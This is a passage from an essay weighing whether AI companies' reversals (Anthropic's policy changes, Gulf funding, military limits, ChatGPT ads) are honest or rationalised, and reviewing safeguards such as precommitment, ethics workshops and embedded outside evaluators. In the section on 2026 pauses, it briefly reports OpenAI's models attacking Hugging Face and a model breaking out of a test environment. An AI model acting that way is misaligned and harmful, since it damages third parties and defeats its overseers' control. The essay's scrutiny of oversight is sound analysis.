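At least two early investors reportedly left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it led the field. Some employees said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority for a while but never an explicit commitment. That may be accurate, but it would mean that investors had relied on a commitment that no one at the company thought they had made.

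The critics also cite Anthropic's lobbying. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the law should require testing of advanced models. The following year, Anthropic asked California legislators to remove provisions from a safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state penalise a company before any catastrophe happened. It argued that safety practices were too immature for the state to prescribe. The critics, who rely partly on unnamed sources, say that Anthropic softened its opposition only after its own staff objected. If so, employees at least partly restrained the company by appealing to its mission.

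The critics' most interesting argument is that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, some revisions should have made the company stricter, but the critics think nearly all of them made it less strict. If each of the four changes to the policy was equally likely to tighten or loosen it, the chance that all four would loosen it is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. That looks suspicious, but the changes were not independent, since one discovery, such as the government's inaction, could justify several of them. The critics also chose which changes to count, and left out some that made the company stricter, such as Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply stricter safeguards to a model before it was sure the model required them. Its later agreement to give outside evaluators more access is also evidence against a steady loosening.

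The critics' own motives may also affect their accounts. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, which makes a similar case, describes itself as "not a balanced analysis" because Anthropic's staff had already argued the other side.

The critics doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could resist commercial pressure. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus, which describes the business to possible investors. Mowshowitz concludes from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. How well the trust can protect the company's purpose therefore depends partly on the beliefs of employees, who own shares. Public shareholders will have no say in running the company, according to the Los Angeles Times. This should protect the mission from impatient investors,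 but it also means the founders couldn't blame a shareholder vote if they gave up a safeguard for revenue.

The test of direction gives much the same result for Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI moved from non-profit financing to investors and later to advertisers. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements included secret promises not to criticise the company. In 2024, after OpenAI's similar agreements had become public, Anthropic said it was removing them. Even Anthropic's critics tend to think the other frontier companies are worse.

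### Investment from the Gulf

According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on moral and national security grounds. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had also written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent abuses in authoritarian countries. In July 2025 he wrote to staff to explain why the company would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his estimate that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and his view that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

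Amodei conceded the plan would "enrich dictators". He also thought investors might gain some soft power, because Anthropic would hope for more of their money later. He proposed that Anthropic take whatever money it could get without conditions and refuse if investors asked for anything else.

Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called this an "ethical reversal". Anthropic did reverse its decision, but Amodei still thought it was bad to enrich the governments concerned. He argued that staying at the frontier mattered more. This is closer to an open compromise than to a rationalisation. If he was deceiving himself, it was probably about something narrower, such as how easily the company could refuse an investor it hoped to ask for more money.

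He was right about who would gain. Qatar's state fund invested in three successive rounds from September 2025, according to Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser, co-led the second. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, MGX had a paper gain of roughly $20 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). MGX also owned stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so a refusal by Anthropic would not have kept it out of the industry.

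Amodei's claim that Anthropic needed Gulf money is easier to check now than in 2025. By the time of the prospectus, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count. In hindsight, it could have come this far without Gulf investment. However, Amodei could not have known how much other investors would provide, and Anthropic has since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times what it holds.

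A justification based on need should weaken as the need does. MGX was among the funds that led Anthropic's February 2026 round, although the company's announcement also named more than 20 other significant investors besides the lead funds. If Amodei's reasoning had not changed, he would have to explain why those other investors could not have replaced MGX. The company may have a good answer, for instance that it expected to need all of them again within months.

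There is little evidence of how staff reacted. Someone gave the message to *Wired*, which suggests that at least one person with access wanted outsiders to read it.

### Contracts with the military

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. OpenAI's rules for its products prohibited military uses until January 2024. By 2026 both companies were making agreements with the American military without breaking any published ban.

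Anthropic also worked with the military but would not let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed it to accept broader terms, and Anthropic refused. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports that the Pentagon then officially designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it had secured similar limits.

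Anthropic's refusal is difficult to explain as a rationalisation of self-interest, because it lost the company business and antagonised the government. The dispute still troubled the company months later. According to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors in October. The company may also have gained something, since a public refusal appeals to recruits who care about the mission and to customers who distrust the government, but few executives would choose this as the cheapest way to attract them.

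Holding to the limits did not make Amodei's account of his rivals reliable. In the leaked memo, he called OpenAI's employees gullible. He later apologised, saying that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Semafor interpreted the apology as an attempt to placate the White House. If that is right, the memo may be a better guide than the apology to what he thought, but an angry message to his own staff about a competitor is a poor source for a fair judgement of that competitor.

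Some OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, although their own company stood to gain from the dispute. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI amid the same controversy. These employees evidently held both companies to the same standard, which someone merely rationalising for their employer would have avoided.

Outsiders need to read the contracts to judge OpenAI's claim that its agreement protected the same principles. If its executives had found a better way to secure the limits, the terms should let someone outside the department check how it uses the models, and OpenAI should be prepared to withdraw the models. If the executives mainly wanted the contract, vague terms that both sides could describe as they liked would have been enough.

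Google's explanation for dropping its promise is broader and harder to check. Its executives may have changed their minds because the world had become more dangerous since 2018, or because military contracts had become more valuable. Either reason would lead Google to take such contracts, so it would be more informative to know whether it has refused any profitable military work since 2025, and on what grounds.

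### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman described advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, including the free version. It said the advertisements would help more people use its products without paying, and promised that they would not influence the model's answers.

OpenAI gained a new source of revenue, and free users gained a service that somebody else would help to pay for. The second benefit is real, since many of them could not afford a subscription. But free access can justify only as much advertising as it takes to pay for it. Suppose that free users cost OpenAI $6 billion a year and that advertisements bring in $4 billion. The company can fairly say that the advertisements support free access. If they later bring in $15 billion, $9 billion of that needs some other justification. (These figures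 are invented.)

If Altman changed his mind because of evidence, he should be able to say what OpenAI tried before its last resort, advertising, and why it was not enough. If he was rationalising, the company would probably keep citing free access as its reason for advertising even after the revenue had paid for that access several times over. Outsiders could also watch whether OpenAI still keeps advertisements separate from answers after a quarter of poor financial results. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned over the plan, predicted that the separation would not last.

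The National (2026) reports that Anthropic took advantage of OpenAI's difficulty by running Super Bowl advertisements with the line "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude". Refusing advertisements is easier for Anthropic than it would have been for OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support. The refusal also helped to sell Claude. An employee may be right to be proud that Claude carries no advertisements, but the policy does not show what Anthropic would do if a principle cost it its largest source of income.

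### How people judge a changed moral position

Critics accused the company of hypocrisy over each of these reversals. People readily make this accusation, even when they agree with the new position. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, proposed that audiences treat a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a practical one, and so blame leaders more for abandoning it.

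Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one of 15 studies. Nearly 800 people recruited online read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician gave either a moral reason, such as justice, or a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. Participants then learned that the politician had changed sides. They rated politicians who had begun with a moral reason as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had begun with a practical one, but no more courageous. Participants who agreed with the new position were only slightly more forgiving.

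Other studies in the series replaced the politician with a manager choosing a supplier or with business leaders deciding whether to use sex to sell a product. Not every study found a significant effect, but the pooled data from nearly 6,000 participants showed a modest effect that supported the main result. When a leader had changed sides after a transformative experience, such as spending time with someone on death row, participants still thought the leader was hypocritical but also more courageous.

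Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, reasonably objects that such studies leave out details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. A company could provide these details. Anthropic provided one by describing what it had learned from its tests, but it would have been more convincing if it had also said how much money a pause would have cost.

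These results give executives who use moral language a reason to hide their changes of mind. A leader who expects people to call her a hypocrite may say that the principle has stayed the same and only its application has changed. Anthropic called its policy "a living document" in its announcement, which may be accurate but also makes a large change sound routine. Executives could also protect themselves by promising less at the start. Under its new policy, Anthropic presents its plans as goals rather than firm commitments, so people will probably blame it less if it misses them. Critics should remember that people would have a strong impression of hypocrisy even if Anthropic had been right to change.

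### Restraints that cost money

In 2026 two companies also slowed their AI development at some cost to themselves. OpenAI paused training its most advanced models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers' concerns helped stop the release. Anthropic paused some of the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and error. Both companies had long said they would slow down if safety required it.

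These decisions benefited customers, competitors' shareholders and anyone a faulty model would have harmed. The companies lost time and probably revenue. A simple rationalisation account, in which executives always find a moral reason to go faster, does not predict these outcomes.

However, the pauses followed public incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and an executive who cared only about money might also have paused. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs $400 million and prevents a 10 per cent chance of an accident. Before any bad publicity, an accident would cost the company $2 billion in lost customers and legal bills, so the pause would save an expected $200 million, less than it costs. After one public incident, a second might cost $6 billion, because customers would leave and governments would step in. The same pause would then save an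 expected $600 million, making it profitable even if the executive cared no more about safety than before.

The evidence had changed too. An executive who had doubted that a model would break out of a test environment now knew that one had. An executive would therefore probably pause after a public incident whether she was protecting her company's reputation, had learned something about the danger, or had always taken her company's promises seriously. Most executives probably fit all three descriptions to some degree.

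OpenAI's records would be better evidence if they showed that it also delayed models over faults nobody outside the company knew about, because reputation would then explain less of its behaviour. The length of the pauses also matters. A company was probably responding to the fault if it resumed training once its engineers had fixed it, and to press coverage if it resumed when that coverage faded.

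Neither company has promised to go on doing this alone. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Anthropic uses "Company Purpose" 42 times in the prospectus, by the Los Angeles Times's count, but warns that it may not achieve that purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a business professor, David Hsu, who objects that Anthropic wants investors' money to build increasingly independent systems while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warnings reveal little about what its executives privately expect. But if a company has told investors it will not slow down alone, it can more easily say later that it never promised to.

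### What the cases show together

No single account of motives fits all five cases. Anthropic lost too much by refusing to widen its military contract for its stated reasons to be a convenient excuse. Amodei's message about Gulf money was franker than a typical excuse. The decisions to drop the pledge to pause and to introduce advertisements are more doubtful. The companies' reasons for them were at least partly true, but the companies adopted those reasons when their old positions had become expensive.

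Revenue seems to have had a clearer effect on when the companies reconsidered their principles than on what they concluded. Anthropic had known since 2023 that it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, but it rewrote the policy when it expected to need them soon. An honest executive can behave like this, because nobody has time to reconsider every commitment and the expensive ones are harder to ignore. But the result is biased, because a company that re-examines only the principles that cost it money will find the mistakes in those and keep any mistaken principle that is profitable. It could reduce the bias by reviewing the principles that cost it little just as often.

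The cases may also make Anthropic look worse than it is compared with its rivals. The company appears in most of them partly because it made specific promises that outsiders could check. Outsiders can't easily show that a company has broken a vaguer promise, such as one to benefit humanity or preserve a balance of power. If observers punish only broken promises, executives will learn to make vague promises, and staff who object to a launch will have fewer specific commitments to cite.

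A company's decision to hold back a model deserves as much scrutiny as a decision to back away from its principles. After a public incident, a company may withhold a model because its staff think releasing it would be wrong, because another scandal would do too much damage to the business, or both. Employees who cite such a pause as proof that their company puts safety first should be able to name a time when it gave up something valuable and nobody outside the company was watching.

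## Practices meant to keep justifications honest

Executives and staff can make rationalising harder before they face their next expensive decision. They can set their standards early, train people to notice moral questions, let outsiders judge the evidence, and make it safe for colleagues to object. Each practice disrupts a different part of the process that leads people to believe what they have a stake in believing, though staff can get around all of them.

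### Deciding before the stake can interfere

Committing in advance prevents people from choosing a standard, or interpreting the evidence, to suit the answer they want. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested whether people would accept such a limit on themselves. More than 9,000 people played advisers who recommended one of two products to a client. Product A was worth $1.20 to the client on average. Product B was equally likely to be good, worth $1.60 on average, or bad, worth $0.80 on average. Each adviser saw one random payout from B, either $2 or nothing, and earned 15 cents for recommending one particular product.

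Suppose the commission is for B, and the payout she sees is nothing. A bad B pays nothing 60 per cent of the time and a good one 20 per cent, so the chance that B is bad is now

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 per cent

This makes B worth 0.75 × $0.80 + 0.25 × $1.60, or $1.00. Recommending it would earn the adviser 15 cents and cost the client 20 cents on average.

In the first experiment, some advisers learned about the commission before they saw the payout, and others afterwards. When the commission conflicted with the client's interest, 79 per cent of the first group recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 per cent of the second. Showing advisers both facts at once worked no better than showing them the commission first.

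Saccardo and Serra-Garcia explain this with a model in which an adviser takes the commission if it is greater than m × r, where m is how much she would mind knowingly giving bad advice, measured in money, and r is how likely she thinks it is that the advice is bad. Suppose m is 18 cents (an invented figure). If she is certain the advice is bad, she will refuse any commission up to 18 cents. If she can bring r down to 0.8, she will accept any commission above 14.4 cents. People who see the evidence first pay more attention to it, so they are less able to lower r.

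Other advisers could choose whether to see the evidence or their commission first. When neither option cost anything, 45 per cent of ordinary online participants and 55 per cent of people who said they worked in finance or law chose the evidence. When seeing the evidence first cost a third of the commission, 30 per cent still chose it, while 41 per cent chose to see the commission first when that cost the same amount. Those who preferred to see the evidence first also made less selfish choices in a separate task.

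Wanting to see the evidence before the commission was not enough to prevent selfish advice. The computer sometimes overruled an adviser's choice of order. When it did, those who had wanted the evidence first behaved about as selfishly as those who had wanted the commission first. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, the two groups differed by about 20 percentage points. A company should impose a safeguard like seeing the evidence first on everyone, because the people who volunteer for it tend to need it least.

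AI staff can't forget that they own shares, but their company could ask reviewers to judge test results from several models with the names removed, or record which result would stop a launch before anyone runs the test. Neither would fully solve the problem, since most advisers in the better condition still acted in their own interest. Raising the stakes a hundredfold made no significant difference to the effect of the order, but even the higher commission was only about $15.

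A commitment is weaker if the company can rewrite it. An adviser who had seen the evidence first could not undo that order, but Anthropic could revise its pledge to pause when it expected to have to keep it. Staff who can change a rule under pressure only need to persuade themselves that the rule is out of date, rather than that the model is safe. Their shares can bias one judgement as easily as the other.

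A rule that nobody can change would be dangerous, because some rules are mistaken. One compromise is to let changes apply only to models the company has not started training. The people relaxing the rule would then rarely know which launch they were helping, so they would be in roughly the same position as an adviser who has not yet heard about her commission.

### Ethics training and reminders

Training is meant to prevent ethical fading. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops held for engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Six of the seven authors work at Google or Google DeepMind or did this research while at Google, and they were studying a method they had developed and run themselves.

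A workshop lasts a day or two. Facilitators tell a story about the team's technology in a future setting, and participants play users, regulators, affected communities and people who want to misuse it. They then discuss whose interests are at stake. Finally, they add commitments, such as an investigation or a design change, to their project plans. Facilitators also invite participants to ask whether they should pursue the project.

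Playing the role of someone the product might hurt could interrupt a rationalisation, because it makes an engineer consider whether her argument would convince a person who gains nothing from the launch. But the study can't show that this happens, because Lange and colleagues did not formally measure outcomes or follow up systematically, and every team had volunteered. Their main result is a list of 24 ways workshops lose engineers' trust, which they offer as hypotheses for others to test. For example, engineers may dismiss a facilitator who doesn't understand the technology, or the group may settle on a superficial consensus while minority views go unspoken. These problems arose even in teams that had asked for a workshop.

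The method also depends on engineers seeing ethical reflection as helpful to their project. That probably makes them listen, but a team that enjoys the workshop could leave with better moral arguments for what it already planned to do. The experiments on professional philosophers found that they were no better than other people at resisting manipulated judgements, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

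Moral reminders are much cheaper than workshops. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) asked some participants to recall the Ten Commandments and others to recall ten books they had read in high school. Both groups then solved puzzles for a reward. Among participants who had a chance to cheat, those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books, which suggested that the reminder had made them more honest.

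*Registered replication report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined results from many laboratories that repeated the experiment to a plan fixed in advance. In the main analysis of 19 replications and 4,674 people, participants with a chance to cheat claimed on average 0.11 more puzzles after the moral reminder than without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so any reduction in cheating was probably tiny.

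Other moral messages may still work. A signed honesty pledge reduced false reports in Burbano and Chiles's first experiment, perhaps because it was a promise about the job people were doing. A poster of company values in the lift is more like a reminder of the Ten Commandments than such a promise. Reminders can only help people who have stopped thinking about ethics, so they would not help a release manager who has an elaborate moral case for launching early.

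### Evaluators from outside the company

Staff may accept a weak argument because everyone who checks it wants it to succeed. An outside reviewer who holds no shares in the company can catch the weakness. In May 2026, the non-profit METR reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, the report relied on a survey of model use whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. The conclusion could still have been true, but Anthropic's own staff had accepted the argument.

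In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* reports that Dario Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access".

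Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that by early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

Anthropic set out its terms with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It created three levels of access, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has the highest level and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce have published some of their terms,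 in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
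| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Its own report after redactions, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

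OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

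In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about rationalisation, because an assessor who studies only a model's behaviour will not learn how staff persuaded themselves that behaviour was acceptable.

Evaluators can also have a stake in the company they assess. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, but the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant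 business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because OpenAI approves the staff Transluce embeds there and decides whether to grant their requests for more access.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners answer to a regulator, while AI companies choose their own evaluators and could stop inviting them.

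An evaluator with no stake could still be wrong, because tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. With evidence this weak, an outsider can expose overconfidence but may not be able to say how much confidence is justified.

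### Protected dissent and personal red lines

Protecting people who object can stop a rationalisation from spreading. In Bénabou's model, nobody gains by being the first to face bad news. An employee who can object without risking her job has less to lose by going first, and her colleagues may then find it easier to join her.

Dissenters and outside evaluators also need each other. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. If an OpenAI employee who isn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say publicly when OpenAI declines. OpenAI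 says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

The rules may protect trade secrets, but they do little for an employee who is afraid of her manager. The October dismissals have probably made such fear more common, whatever the reason for them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help. Even then, a manager could punish an objector without breaking any rule, by leaving her out of the next project.

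An employee sets a personal red line by stating in advance what would make her leave the company. The practice is meant to fix her limit before small compromises can move it. Without a red line, she can decide what is intolerable after she knows what the company has done and how much her shares are worth.

Lovkush, a blogger with friends in AI safety, describes proposing this at a party to an Anthropic researcher who makes models more capable. The researcher objected that people would treat it as a checkbox exercise and copy out a standard statement that had no consequences. Lovkush then suggested that staff post a short statement every six months saying that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their work and decided to stay or leave. He thought few people would post this without having reflected, whereas they might publish red lines honestly and later change their minds.

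By the end, Lovkush was offering a private conversation every six months instead. The researcher said this would feel like an inquisition, but then began to ask how Lovkush would like a similar conversation about the big things in his own life, and both saw that he would find it useful. Lovkush came away confident that part of the researcher believed they should not work at Anthropic. A few exchanges at a party, which he says he remembers poorly, are weak evidence for that, and the researcher may have just wanted to enjoy the evening.

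Carlsmith published his doubts about Anthropic before joining it, which is similar to what Lovkush wants. Lovkush also points to the reception of Alex Turner's post explaining why he left Google DeepMind. An explanation given on leaving can inform others, but it does not commit the writer in the way a prior statement might.

There is little evidence that red lines work. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's results give some reason for doubt, because advisers who wanted to be honest did no better than the rest unless the procedure helped them. The only people who enforce a red line are the person who drew it and anyone who remembers it. A red line could even do harm if the person who drew it treats everything short of it as acceptable, or if a careful tester feels obliged to resign when she could have done more good by staying.

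### The release decision with these practices in place

The invented release team has two weeks for testing, and its testers want six. Suppose that before training began, the company had decided not to launch any model until the long trials were complete, and to apply any change to this rule only to later models. The member who wants to keep the launch date could still argue that the rule is too strict, and she might be right, but persuading the company would not get this model out any sooner. The company could, however, lose its two large customers while waiting for trials that find nothing.

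A workshop would be most useful months earlier, when the team was drawing up the schedule and nobody had promised customers a date. An engineer who had role-played a hospital administrator facing a cyberattack might then have asked for more time with the outside specialists. A workshop in the final two weeks would achieve less, because most people would already have taken a side.

An embedded evaluator working under METR's terms could look up what the later weeks of testing had found in earlier models. If two of the last five models had shown a serious fault only after the third week (another invented figure), she could publish her view that two weeks were not enough. The company could launch anyway, but the claim that the automated tests cover the worst dangers would be much harder to defend. She could help less with the argument that the rival's habits would otherwise become the industry's,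 since she can't forecast that any better than the team can.

If the company protected dissent, a junior tester could tell the evaluator, without asking the release lead first, that the specialists' session had been too short. A colleague might also have written a year earlier that she would leave if the company shortened the long trials. She would now have to resign, persuade the release lead to wait, or explain to everyone who had read her statement why this case was different. If she had written only that she would leave when the company stopped taking safety seriously, she could stay, because everyone on the release team would say it still did.
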